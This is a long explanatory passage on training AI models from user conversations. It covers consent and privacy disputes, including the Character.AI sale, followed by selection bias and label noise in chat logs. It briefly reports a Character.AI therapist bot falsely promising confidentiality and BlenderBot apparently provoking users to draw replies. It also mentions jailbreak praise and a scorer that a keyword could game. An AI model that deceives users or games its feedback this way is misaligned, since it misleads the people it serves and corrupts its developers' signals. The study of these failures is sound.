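An opt-out works only for the future because a developer can't simply delete one customer's chat from a trained model. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, slightly for each example, and the adjustments from millions of examples overlap. The developer can leave the chat out of the next model, but the only reliable way to remove its influence from the current one is to train again without it. The law doesn't always require this, since under the GDPR withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful.

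People may also be able to recover a conversation from a model trained on it. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, points out that models can retain personal information from their training data, and that people can sometimes extract it. Deleting the stored chats therefore doesn't guarantee that their contents are gone from the model.

De-identification programs can easily find a phone number, but they can miss a sentence like "I'm the only vet in the village and my surgery flooded in March", which contains no name but identifies one person to anyone who lives nearby. Even searches, which contain far less information than conversations, can identify people. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches with a number in place of each user's name, and New York Times reporters traced one user, a widow in Georgia,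 from her searches.

The desk can still reduce the risk by having a small team compute the seven-day label and then replace each customer number with a random code before passing the chats to the people who train the model. Under the GDPR, the chats remain personal data in the desk's hands while it keeps the key to the codes. If it destroys the key, it can no longer find a customer's chats to delete them at her request or add a later outcome.

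In the invented log, suppose that customers object to the use of 175 of the 3,500 newer chats, which leaves 3,325. To be cautious, the desk asks for consent to use the 6,500 older chats and gets it for 1,300. Screening then removes 125 chats that contain health details or another person's account details. This leaves 4,500 chats, less than half of the original 10,000, and the customers who remain may differ from the rest.

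### What the main chatbots do by default

Most major chatbots are trained on consumers' conversations unless the user opts out, as Barrett reported in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (2026). The terms vary by company. Under OpenAI's 2025 policies, it could train on chats from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opted out, but by default it did not train on business customers' chats. If someone who had opted out gave a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI could still use the whole conversation for training, which few users probably expected.

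Anthropic didn't train on consumer chats by default until August 2025, when it asked users of Claude to choose. The switch in its notice was already set to "on". People who left it on also agreed that Anthropic could keep their data for five years instead of 30 days. Turning the switch off later keeps new chats out of training, but doesn't affect models already trained. Google's terms for Gemini that year also allowed training by default for adults, and Google could keep chats for up to three years if its human reviewers had read them, even if the user deleted their history.

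Human review of chatbot conversations became a public issue in September 2026, when *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and rate the replies. Part of their job was to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. This is a reasonable way to correct for ratings that reward flattery, but it means strangers read what people told the chatbot.

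The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI first runs the chats through a program called Privacy Filter. The company acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can still get through. Constantin reports that OpenAI warns on the filter's page that the program can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when context is limited. Reviewers may also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes indicates where the person lives. Cox's publication, 404 Media, asked OpenAI where it told users that people might read their chats. OpenAI didn't answer, but pointed to a help page after the story came out. Anthropic confirmed that people also review chats from users who have the training setting on, and Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats.

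Two ChatGPT users then filed a proposed class action, which Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* summarises. They allege that OpenAI misled them about the privacy of their conversations and had outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent.

A suit filed on 13 October challenges the agreement itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026), a parent of two children in Hawaii, aged 12 and 16, argues that ChatGPT's terms are void for minors under California law. The parent alleges that a child can open an account just by giving a name, claiming to be at least 13 and clicking "Continue". If a court agreed that the terms are void, OpenAI would not have valid permission from children who had clicked, even if its records showed that they had agreed. No court had ruled on these allegations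 when the suit was filed.

### Therapy records

Talkspace, a US company that connects patients with therapists by phone, video and text, announced in 2025 that it was building language models for mental health. Fierce Healthcare's *Talkspace boosts AI investments, plans to build out behavioral health LLMs* reports that Talkspace would train them on de-identified records from millions of therapeutic interactions over 12 years. Patients who wrote to a therapist in the early years could not have anticipated such a model. Talkspace's public page *AI supports high-quality, human-first care* stresses HIPAA compliance, encryption and guidance from clinicians, but doesn't mention asking patients for permission to train on their therapy records. HIPAA doesn't require Talkspace to ask if the de-identification meets its standard.

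Slingshot AI makes a mental health chatbot called Ash. *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company's model learned from more than 100,000 hours of transcripts from services across the United States, that the patients gave permission, and that the services removed identifying details before sending anything. A separate opt-in covers de-identified data from people who use the app. Hull and Zhang work for Slingshot, so this is the company's own account.

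Asking patients for permission is the better practice, since de-identification works least well in therapy. The substance of a session is the patient's account of her childhood, job and marriage, and removing it would leave nothing to train on. De-identification at source also has the same drawbacks as destroying the key to the desk's codes. A patient who changes her mind can't have her transcript removed, and the service has to attach any outcome label, such as a later symptom score, before it sends the transcript.

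Neither arrangement covers permission from the therapists, who wrote or spoke the half of each session that a therapy model has to imitate. A patient can't give that permission for them.

### Crisis Text Line and Loris

An earlier case shows that a technically valid agreement may not be enough to sustain data sharing. Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose volunteers exchange text messages with people in distress, some of them suicidal. It set up a for-profit company, Loris, and gave it anonymised data from these conversations. Loris sold software to help customer service agents write with more empathy. In January 2022 Politico reported on the arrangement. The charity replied that it had removed identifying details and that texters had accepted its terms, which it linked to at the start of a conversation. Three days after the report, it stopped sharing data and asked Loris to delete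 what it had received.

A person who texts a suicide line at night is in no state to read terms of service, and can't easily go elsewhere. Many texters might have agreed to let the charity train better crisis volunteers on their messages, but improving complaint handling at businesses is hard to connect with why they wrote. The volunteers also had a grievance, because they had given their time to a charity and their conversations had helped a commercial product. Crisis Text Line held a stake in Loris and expected a share of its revenue, so some of the benefit would have returned to the service, but that didn't persuade its critics.

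### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, and many of its users have been children. Kentucky's attorney general sued the company in January 2026, alleging in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026) that it "retroactively" repurposed users' data to fine-tune its language model without their consent. The state also alleges that the company collected children's emotional disclosures, engagement metrics and behavioural cues to improve the model without their parents' permission. The metrics and cues are a form of implicit feedback.

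According to Jones, Character.AI discloses that it trains on users' interactions. But when consumer groups tested a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist, it told them that anything they shared "stays just between you and me".

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and sought to sell its assets. It argued that its privacy policy already allowed it to transfer user data, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). State attorneys general disagreed, quoting the policy's statement that "we do not sell personal information", as Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports. Both sides could cite the same policy because privacy policies commonly promise not to sell data while reserving the right to transfer it with the business.

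Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for handling user data, but Character.AI's 48-page draft contract included none of them, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). On 14 November the company named an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. The bidder offered $10 million in cash and would take on some liabilities. The judge let this bid open the auction only if the company disclosed who was behind it. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) identifies the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The deal placed no privacy limits on the buyer, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026).

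By late November, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale of Character.AI's assets. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) puts the number of US accounts at more than 21 million, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The chats were linked to users' profiles, and the data included the company's risk scores for users it had flagged. On 18 November, an official appointed a consumer privacy ombudsman, who advises the court on how a sale would affect people's privacy but can't block it.

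Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid that Character.AI valued at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer. It says the new owner will keep the service running and needs the data so that people can still reach their accounts and chat histories. The transfer excludes the accounts of users under 18 and their associated data. The court still had to approve the sale, at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

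The exclusion of minors is a real concession, but it depends on Character.AI knowing which users are minors. Kentucky alleges that children could get past the company's age limits by entering a false date of birth. Those children's accounts would look like adults' accounts, so their chats would pass to the buyer.

The sale also includes the AI models. If Character.AI trained them on children's conversations, as Kentucky alleges, excluding the children's accounts from the sale doesn't remove what the models learned. The attorneys general had asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data, and cited cases in which the FTC had ordered companies to destroy such models. In 2022, for example, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy any models it had built with personal information collected from children under 13 through its Kurbo programme.

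An order like that is practical only if somebody knows which data went into which model. According to the states' filings that Jones cites, Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had kept such records, including which consents and policies applied. The support desk should start a similar list before its first training run. For each of its 4,500 chats, the list should give the date, the notice that applied then, and every model trained on that chat.

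## Finding out who and what is missing from the log

The 4,500 chats that the invented support desk may now use are a selective sample of its customers' problems. A chat reaches the training data only if the customer chose to write instead of phoning, and then allowed the desk to keep the conversation. It has a rating only if the customer left one. Its outcome shows only what followed the one reply the agent gave. Each of these steps is a filter, and whatever it removes is missing from all the later steps.

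Selection bias is the error that results when the recorded or labelled cases differ systematically from the cases one wants to learn about. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't reduce it. For example, a million chats from a help desk include no records of customers who only phone.

### Who uses the service

The desk can look for missing customers by comparing the log with a record from a different source. Suppose 20% of its customers own its oldest printer model, but only 5% of the chats are about it. Either that printer rarely fails or its owners phone when it does, and the desk can check its call records to find out which.

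Academic researchers rarely have access to a company's records, so much of their work on real conversations with AI uses two public logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The way each log was set up attracted unusual users.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, describe a free website where people could talk to 25 language models. Visitors could chat with one model or put the same question to two and compare the answers. The site kept them interested with a public leaderboard, so many came to test the models and had no real problem to solve. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) calls the conversations evaluation sessions and finds that they contain many adversarial and explicit prompts, especially near the start. Most of the questions concern coding and software. Some groups of prompts follow the same template, and Zheng and colleagues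 suspect that people submitted them in batches with a script.

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes free chatbots, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, that the researchers hosted on Hugging Face, a site used mainly by AI developers. They asked users for consent twice but didn't require an account. At the time, using GPT-4 in ChatGPT required a paid subscription. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that the free chatbots may have appealed to people with lower incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people who wanted to push the model into producing prohibited content. The second suggestion fits the fact that about 30% of the conversations came from Russia, China and Hong Kong, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT. *Trust No Bot* (2024) also warns that the arrangement may have encouraged sensitive or disallowed requests.

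| | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat, first full release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | April to August 2023 | April 2023 to May 2024 |
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 1,039,785 |
| Different IP addresses | 210,479 | 204,736 |
| Messages in English | 78% | 53% |
| Most common requests | Coding and software | Creative writing |
| User messages that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged | 3.1% (from a small sample) | 6.1% |
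| Times and user identifiers | Neither | Both |

Creative writing accounted for 62% of a sample of English conversations in WildChat, and coding for only 7%. *WildVis* (2024), which maps both logs by topic, found that some of this writing came from a distinct cluster of users composing prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compares a later and larger release of WildChat with conversations from about 12,000 randomly sampled users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among users active on ten days or fewer, creative writing came up in 3.5% of Copilot conversations and 21.6% of WildChat conversations. For programming, the shares were 5.1% and 14.5%. Questions about travel were about five times as common on Copilot. Overall, WildChat users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Copilot's users aren't a neutral baseline, since many presumably came from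 a search engine, but the comparison shows how much the mix of requests depends on where they are collected.

The finding about heavy users is hard to reconcile with *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), which reports that nearly 95% of WildChat's users had only one conversation. WildChat identifies people by a scrambled IP address, so anyone whose address changes counts as several users, which may partly explain the conflict. An experienced chatbot user could also have visited this site only once.

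Identifiers are still useful because they reveal when a few people or programs produced a large part of a log. Zhao and colleagues found one prompt for extracting erotica 3,903 times, from only 211 users. Hicke and Tomlinson traced large spikes in WildChat's later data to prompts that used identical templates for tasks such as translation and appear to come from software. Nobody can run the same checks on LMSYS-Chat-1M because its public release has no timestamps or user identifiers, as *RAW* (2026) points out.

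The kind of user affects what a label means as well as which topics appear. Liu and colleagues scored the quality of prompts in both logs. The prompts that led users to praise the answer were the best on average in WildChat, perhaps because people were pleased to see a hard, specific request done well, but the worst in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Many of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M came from people trying to jailbreak the model (trick it into doing something it was trained to refuse), who praised it to encourage it. A developer who trained a model to imitate praised answers would reinforce good work when using WildChat, but compliance with harmful requests when using LMSYS-Chat-1M.

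*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports an OpenAI experiment that measured how much this kind of mismatch matters. The researchers took the opening parts of real conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and compared how often it misbehaved with the rate in ChatGPT after the model's release. On average, predictions based on recent ChatGPT conversations were off by a factor of 1.75, and those based on WildChat by a factor of 2.44. WildChat was clearly a weaker substitute but still usable, since it predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time.

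### Who allows their conversations to be kept

Asking customers for permission changed the mix of chats in the invented desk's log. Newer chats made up 35% of the original log but 72% of those that customers let the desk use. A model trained on them will learn a lot about this year's printers and much less about older ones. Because the desk also screened out health details, the training data will include few examples of a good agent answering a customer who mentions her illness.

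The desk can detect the first of these changes by comparing the dates and products of the chats it kept with counts for all 10,000. It is much harder to find out whether the people who agreed differ from the rest in ways nobody recorded. Customers who had an embarrassing or infuriating conversation may be the least willing to share it.

Companies with far more data have the same gap. Williams and colleagues based their predictions on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models. They also left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files, and they warn that their estimates best describe the remaining traffic.

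The people who publish a log can also filter it. The public version of WildChat-4.8M contains only conversations that were not flagged as toxic, according to *Worth the Wait?* (2026). This protects readers, but a developer who treated the release as representative would badly underestimate how often users are abusive, and would have few examples for teaching a model how to respond to abuse.

### Who leaves feedback

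To see what happens when only some customers leave ratings, we can return to all 10,000 chats, leaving permission aside. In this invented example, 7,000 customers are satisfied and 3,000 are not. Dissatisfied customers are keener to say how they feel, and 30% of them leave a rating, compared with 10% of satisfied customers. All the ratings are honest.

| | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
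| Customers | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of leaving a rating | 10% | 30% | |
| Ratings in the log | 700 | 900 | 1,600 |
| Ratings divided by the chance | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,600 ratings, 700 are good, so the log shows 44% satisfaction when the true figure is 70%. A reward model trained on these ratings would underestimate how well ordinary replies work. It could also rank replies wrongly. If customers with billing problems complain more readily than customers with printer problems, replies about billing will look worse even when they are just as good.

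The last row of the table shows the standard correction, inverse propensity weighting. The propensity is the probability that a given case is recorded, labelled or given feedback. The method divides each labelled case by its propensity, so that it also stands in for similar cases without a label:

estimated satisfaction = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ/pᵢ

Here N is the number of all chats, and the sum is over the chats with a rating. yᵢ is 1 if the rating is good and 0 if it is bad, and pᵢ is the propensity. Each satisfied customer had a 10% chance of leaving a rating, so each good rating counts as ten. The 700 good ratings count as 7,000 of the 10,000 chats, or 70%.

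The method works best when the propensity depends on something the desk has recorded. Permission is an example, because it depends on the chat's date, which the desk has for every chat. The desk kept 20% of the older chats, so each one it kept can count as five, provided that the customers who agreed resemble those who didn't.

With ratings, however, the propensity depends on whether the customer was satisfied, which is exactly what the desk doesn't know about the other 8,400. The log contains only three relevant numbers, which are 10,000 chats, 700 good ratings and 900 bad ones. Many different situations would produce them:

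| Customers who are really satisfied | Share of satisfied customers who rate | Share of dissatisfied customers who rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 35% | 11.25% |
| 4,375 | 16% | 16% |
| 7,000 | 10% | 30% |
| 9,000 | 7.8% | 90% |

No one can tell these apart by analysing the log alone. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes the problem as two equations with three unknowns. The paper demonstrates it with about 10,000 answers that GPT-4 had already scored, of which roughly 62% counted as good. Simulated users left feedback on some of the answers, and dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to do so as satisfied ones. The raw feedback gave an estimate of 26% good answers. Inverse propensity weighting by topic raised the estimate only to 38%, because it corrected for differences in feedback rates between topics but not between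 satisfied and dissatisfied users. When only the topic affected who left feedback, the same weighting gave an almost exactly correct estimate.

The paper's own method assumes that about 7% of satisfied users leave feedback and that dissatisfied users are about two and a half times as likely to do so. This brought the estimate to 55%, with a range of 38% to 72%. But when satisfaction had no effect on who left feedback, these assumptions were wrong and the method's estimate was off by 12.5 points.

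Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that a company can set the assumed rates from its own counts of good and bad ratings by supposing that about half of all interactions are satisfactory. For the invented desk, this gives rates of 14% and 18%. Dividing the ratings by those rates gives 5,000 satisfied and 5,000 dissatisfied customers, which just repeats the original guess of one half. The full method allows for a poor guess by treating the rates as uncertain, but it can't extract information that the ratings don't contain. Morandi and Viswanathan also recommend checking the result against a small set of interactions that people have judged, which is the more valuable suggestion for the desk.

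The desk could phone 400 customers picked at random from all 10,000, whether or not they had left a rating. If 280 of them were satisfied, the estimate would be 70%, give or take about 4.5 points. The desk could then work out the missing propensities, which are the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied customers leave ratings. If 7,000 customers are satisfied and 700 of them left good ratings, their rate is 10%. If the other 3,000 left 900 bad ratings, their rate is 30%. The 400 phone calls alone give the desk very little to train on, but with these rates it can weight all 1,600 ratings and train on those.

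At ten minutes each, the calls would take about 67 hours, and some people won't answer. Suppose the desk reaches 320 of the 400 people, and 240 of those are satisfied. That is 75% of the people reached, but the share among all 400 could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on the 80 it missed. Calling those 80 again is therefore more useful than adding new names.

Very small propensities make the estimate unstable, even when the desk knows them. At Meta, where about one message in a thousand received a heart, each heart would have to stand for about 1,000 messages. Han and colleagues also found that the hearts clustered in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. In other topics, hearts would presumably be rarer and their weights larger, so a few playful users could change the result. Developers often cap the weights to steady the estimate, but this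 lets some of the bias back in. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* points out that even within a topic, some replies are more likely than others to draw a reaction.

### Which replies were ever tried

A survey can recover the opinions of customers who left no rating, but customers can't report on replies they never received. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty and uses bail as its main example. The court learns whether a defendant would return for his hearing only if the judge releases him, so the judge's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

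D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls the same problem from consulting for a company that made very small loans. The company wanted to know whether a model could decide on applications better than its loan officers. When the model rejected an application that the officers had approved, the company could check whether the borrower had repaid. When the model approved one that the officers had rejected, there was no loan and so no repayment record. The company couldn't safely assume that rejected applicants would have repaid as often as similar applicants the officers had approved, since an officer may have noticed something that nobody wrote down.

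Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. Suppose the invented desk has two supervisors who each rule on 1,000 randomly assigned refund requests. One approves 900 and the other 700. The desk takes the 900 that the lenient supervisor approved and uses a model to reject the 200 with the highest predicted risk of fraud. It knows how the remaining 700 turned out because it paid those refunds. It can then compare the number of frauds among them with the number among the 700 the strict supervisor approved.

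Contraction can't assess a model that is more lenient than the most lenient person. If the model would approve 50 requests that the supervisors refused, anywhere from none to all 50 of them might be fraudulent. D'Amour explains a newer method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that gives this whole range rather than a guess. It can narrow the range with a randomised trial in which, for example, some officers get advice from an AI system and others don't. The two groups approve different cases, so the trial reveals outcomes that would be unknown with either group alone.

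Getting a single figure instead of a range takes stronger assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes that, among cases with the same recorded facts, those with a visible outcome don't differ from the rest. The loan officer's unwritten impressions break this assumption. The paper also assumes that every kind of case had some chance of a visible outcome. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this second assumption is rarely reasonable, because the people whom experts find easy to turn down never appear in the labelled data.

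The same requirement applies to support chats, where it is usually called coverage. A log covers a reply if it contains enough examples of that reply to the same kind of request. Suppose 600 customers of the invented desk reported a broken screen, and the agents offered all of them a replacement. The desk would have good evidence about replacements but none about whether a repair would have satisfied people as well for less money. Inverse propensity weighting doesn't help because it would require dividing by the propensity of a repair, which is zero.

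A model trained on this log will still predict a success rate for repairs by extrapolating from other faults or other replies. That prediction will look like any other, so the desk has to find the gap itself. It can sort its chats into a table, with kinds of request as rows and kinds of reply as columns, and look for empty or nearly empty cells.

A similar table for LMSYS-Chat-1M would be very uneven. Of the million conversations, 490,712 were with one version of Vicuna, the site's default model, and 7,304 were with GPT-4. Zheng and colleagues suggest keeping the users' prompts and generating new answers with other models. This gives a developer more replies to study, but no user has reacted to them.

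### What it costs to fill the gaps

The most reliable way to improve coverage is to vary the replies on purpose. The desk could offer a repair to a small, randomly chosen share of customers with broken screens and compare their outcomes with those of the other customers with broken screens. It would know every propensity exactly because it would set and record the probabilities.

Offering repairs to only a small share of customers limits the harm if repairs turn out badly, but it slows the test. To detect a ten-point difference in satisfaction when about half of customers are satisfied, the desk would need roughly 210 repairs and a much larger group of replacements. If 5% of customers get the offer, the desk needs 4,200 broken screens, seven times as many as the log contains. Offering repairs to half of them reduces the total to 800, but 400 customers then receive the untested reply instead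 of 210. This trade-off matters little to large companies. In their live trial at Meta, Han and colleagues collected at least a million prompts for each version of the chatbot.

The desk should randomise only between replies that a competent agent might reasonably give. It can't tell half the people who report a smoking printer to keep printing, even if the result would be informative. In therapy, the same restriction rules out many of the comparisons a researcher would most like to make.

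Where the desk can't experiment, it can at least state where the model lacks data and restrict the model there. It might let the model choose only replies with at least 50 examples for that kind of request, and pass everything else to an agent. Agents then keep much of the unusual work, and the model can't find a better reply that nobody has tried. The threshold is also a compromise, because 50 randomly chosen examples estimate a success rate only to within about 14 percentage points.

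## Checking whether the labels can be trusted

A recorded label can be wrong, an error researchers call label noise. A chat marked "resolved" may have ended with the customer's printer still not working, and a one-star rating may come from a customer who got a correct answer but disliked the price. Wrong labels don't leave a gap in the log as missing ones do, so the invented support desk has to check for them.

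Some labels are wrong because people answer carelessly, such as a customer who clicks three stars to get rid of a pop-up. Others are wrong because people want to influence the result. Chatbot Arena, the site behind LMSYS-Chat-1M, ranks language models by visitors' votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows that someone who can recognise one model's answers can significantly change the order of the best models by voting only for or against that model. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, found that a model can move by up to five places if just 10% of votes are careless or dishonest.

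At a support desk, the person who labels a chat is often the one with the most to gain from the label. Agents who earn a bonus for each resolved chat may start marking chats as resolved whenever a customer goes quiet. If the share of chats marked resolved rises from 70% to 85% in the first month of such a bonus, but as many customers as before report the same fault again within seven days, the bonus has probably changed how agents label chats rather than how well they solve problems.

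Software that infers a label from the user's next message also makes mistakes. "OK, I'll try the other cable" could come from a satisfied customer or one about to give up.

### Star ratings at eBay

In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) found early on that a large collection of ratings can be of little use. They wanted to improve a system that translated English product titles on eBay into Spanish. Shoppers who moved the mouse over a translated title saw the original and an invitation to rate the translation from one to five stars. The log contained about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles, and half of the titles had five stars.

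Three bilingual annotators then rated 1,000 of the translations. Their average ratings had almost no correlation with the shoppers' (−0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Shoppers gave one title, for a packet of bean seeds, a single star, while the annotators gave it 4.66. Three other annotators judged whether they agreed with 2,000 of the shoppers' ratings. The majority agreed with only 42.3%, mostly the high ones. The sample was balanced across the rating scale, so agreement over the whole log, which has many high ratings, would probably be higher. The low ratings, which a developer needs to find bad translations, were the least reliable.

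The annotators were a poor yardstick too, because they hardly agreed with one another. Their kappa was only 0.12. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 85% of chats and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.85 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.7. The annotators had written instructions for each number of stars, so their low agreement suggests that a string of keywords is hard to rate. Shoppers had no instructions, and Kreutzer and colleagues could not rule out that shoppers were rating the photo, the product or the purchase.

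The researchers used BLEU to measure the effect on training. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. The original system scored 28.38. After training to favour highly rated translations, it scored 28.19 whether the researchers used the real ratings or shuffled them at random, so the real ratings gave no advantage with this method.

Training only on five-star translations gave a much better score, 34.35, but a random selection of the same size reached 34.16 and the whole log reached 34.47. The system improved because it was learning from translations of product titles, which it had not seen before, and the stars added nothing. Without the random selection for comparison, the researchers could easily have credited the ratings.

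eBay's search records were more useful. When a shopper searched in Spanish and clicked on a product, the search revealed which Spanish words she would use for it. Training the system to use those words raised BLEU only slightly, from 34.39 to 34.52, but a measure of how well the titles matched shoppers' searches rose from 63% to 68%. Shoppers had a reason to type an accurate search, and none to give an accurate rating.

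### Random and systematic errors

The harm done by wrong labels depends on whether they favour one kind of behaviour. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of errors in automatic scoring. They call an error random if it depends only on whether the response was really right or wrong, and systematic if it also depends on some other property of the response, such as its format or a keyword.

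In an invented example, the desk's agents have two styles of reply. In style A, they ask the customer to test the fix before the chat ends. In style B, they reassure the customer warmly and close the chat. Style A really solves 70% of problems and style B solves 60%. A faulty script then flips 20% of all labels at random, so the log shows these success rates:

Style A: 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 62%

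Style B: 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 56%

Style A is still ahead, but the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 6. The number of chats needed to detect a gap grows with the square of the factor by which the gap shrinks, so the desk needs (10/6)², or about 2.8, times as many. By the rule of thumb of 4/d² cases per group, it needs about 1,100 chats in each style instead of 400.

More generally, random errors multiply the gap by

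J = 1 − (share of failures marked as successes) − (share of successes marked as failures).

Here J is 1 − 0.2 − 0.2, or 0.6. If J is zero, the labels contain no information, and if it is negative, they are negatively correlated with the truth.

Some models can learn from labels of this kind despite many random errors. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on maths problems and reversed the rewards on 40% of them. Its score on a maths test still rose from about 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

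Now suppose the desk replaces its faulty script with a program that counts a chat as a success if the customer's last message sounds grateful. For style A, the program is wrong about 10% of successes and 10% of failures. It also misses 10% of style B's successes. But style B's agents are so reassuring that 40% of the customers they fail to help thank them anyway, and the program counts those chats as successes:

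Style A: 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 66%

Style B: 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 70%

The worse style now looks better, and more data doesn't correct this. With 100 chats in each style, the desk might still put the 4-point difference down to chance, but with 10,000 in each it would be confident that the worse style was better.

Training can make a systematic labelling error more common, because the model learns to produce whatever triggers it. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2024) describes an example with BlenderBot, a chatbot from Meta. Pang and colleagues labelled each of the bot's past messages as good or bad according to what the user did next, trained a classifier to predict the label, and had the bot choose the highest-scoring of 20 possible replies. When a message counted as good if the user replied at all, the share of controversial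 messages rose from 17% to 24.5%, and people comparing the new replies with the original bot's didn't prefer the new ones. Pang and colleagues suggest that the bot may have been provoking users into answering. When a message counted as good only if the user's reply was joyful and at least five words long, the controversial share fell to 8.5%, and people preferred the new replies.

Gupta and Joshi report a more extreme case, in which researchers deliberately made a program for scoring arithmetic problems accept wrong answers if they contained the word "python". The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under correct scoring. Support chats have no such simple trigger, but the errors in their labels are unlikely to be purely random. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes label noise in practice as often "systematic and ambiguous".

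### Reading the user's next message

Few users leave ratings, so developers often have a language model read each message and infer what the user thought of the previous answer. Liu and colleagues tested how well this works. They took 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat, and labelled every user message after the first by hand, more than 400 in all. A message could contain praise, no feedback, or one of four kinds of negative feedback:

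- repeating or rephrasing the request
- pointing out an error without correcting it
- pointing out an error and correcting it
- asking for something that the answer should have included

Two of the researchers labelled the same conversations, about half of the total. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 on whether it was praise, criticism or neither, and 0.60 on all six categories. People can therefore recognise feedback fairly consistently, though they agree less about which of the six categories it belongs to.

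GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, did much worse, even with definitions and examples in its instructions. It found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. It correctly judged whether a message contained feedback 41.6% of the time. Flagging every message would have been correct 67% of the time, because about two-thirds of the messages in this test contained feedback. On short excerpts, which are easier than whole conversations, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 81%.

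These figures are somewhat doubtful. Liu and colleagues report a higher accuracy, 55%, for distinguishing between praise, criticism and neither. Merging praise and criticism into one category cannot lower accuracy, so they must have calculated accuracy differently for the two tests. Even so, the software was far less reliable than the human readers.

The task is hard for newer models too. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used conversations in which ChatGPT users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. Of 824 user messages, 17.8% came straight after such an answer. The researchers scored each method by the share of its flags that were correct, averaged from its strictest setting to its loosest, so guessing would score 17.8%. GPT-5.1 scored about 26%, and the best method, a small model trained for the task, scored about 33%. In one case, GPT models wrongly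 flagged a user who had been reading about how to build a search function and then changed the subject by pasting in a different piece of code.

No method could score 100% on this test, because some dissatisfied users give no sign of it in their next message. The same problem limits how much a developer can learn from kappa. The readers in Liu and colleagues' study agreed on what the messages said, but nobody asked the users what they thought.

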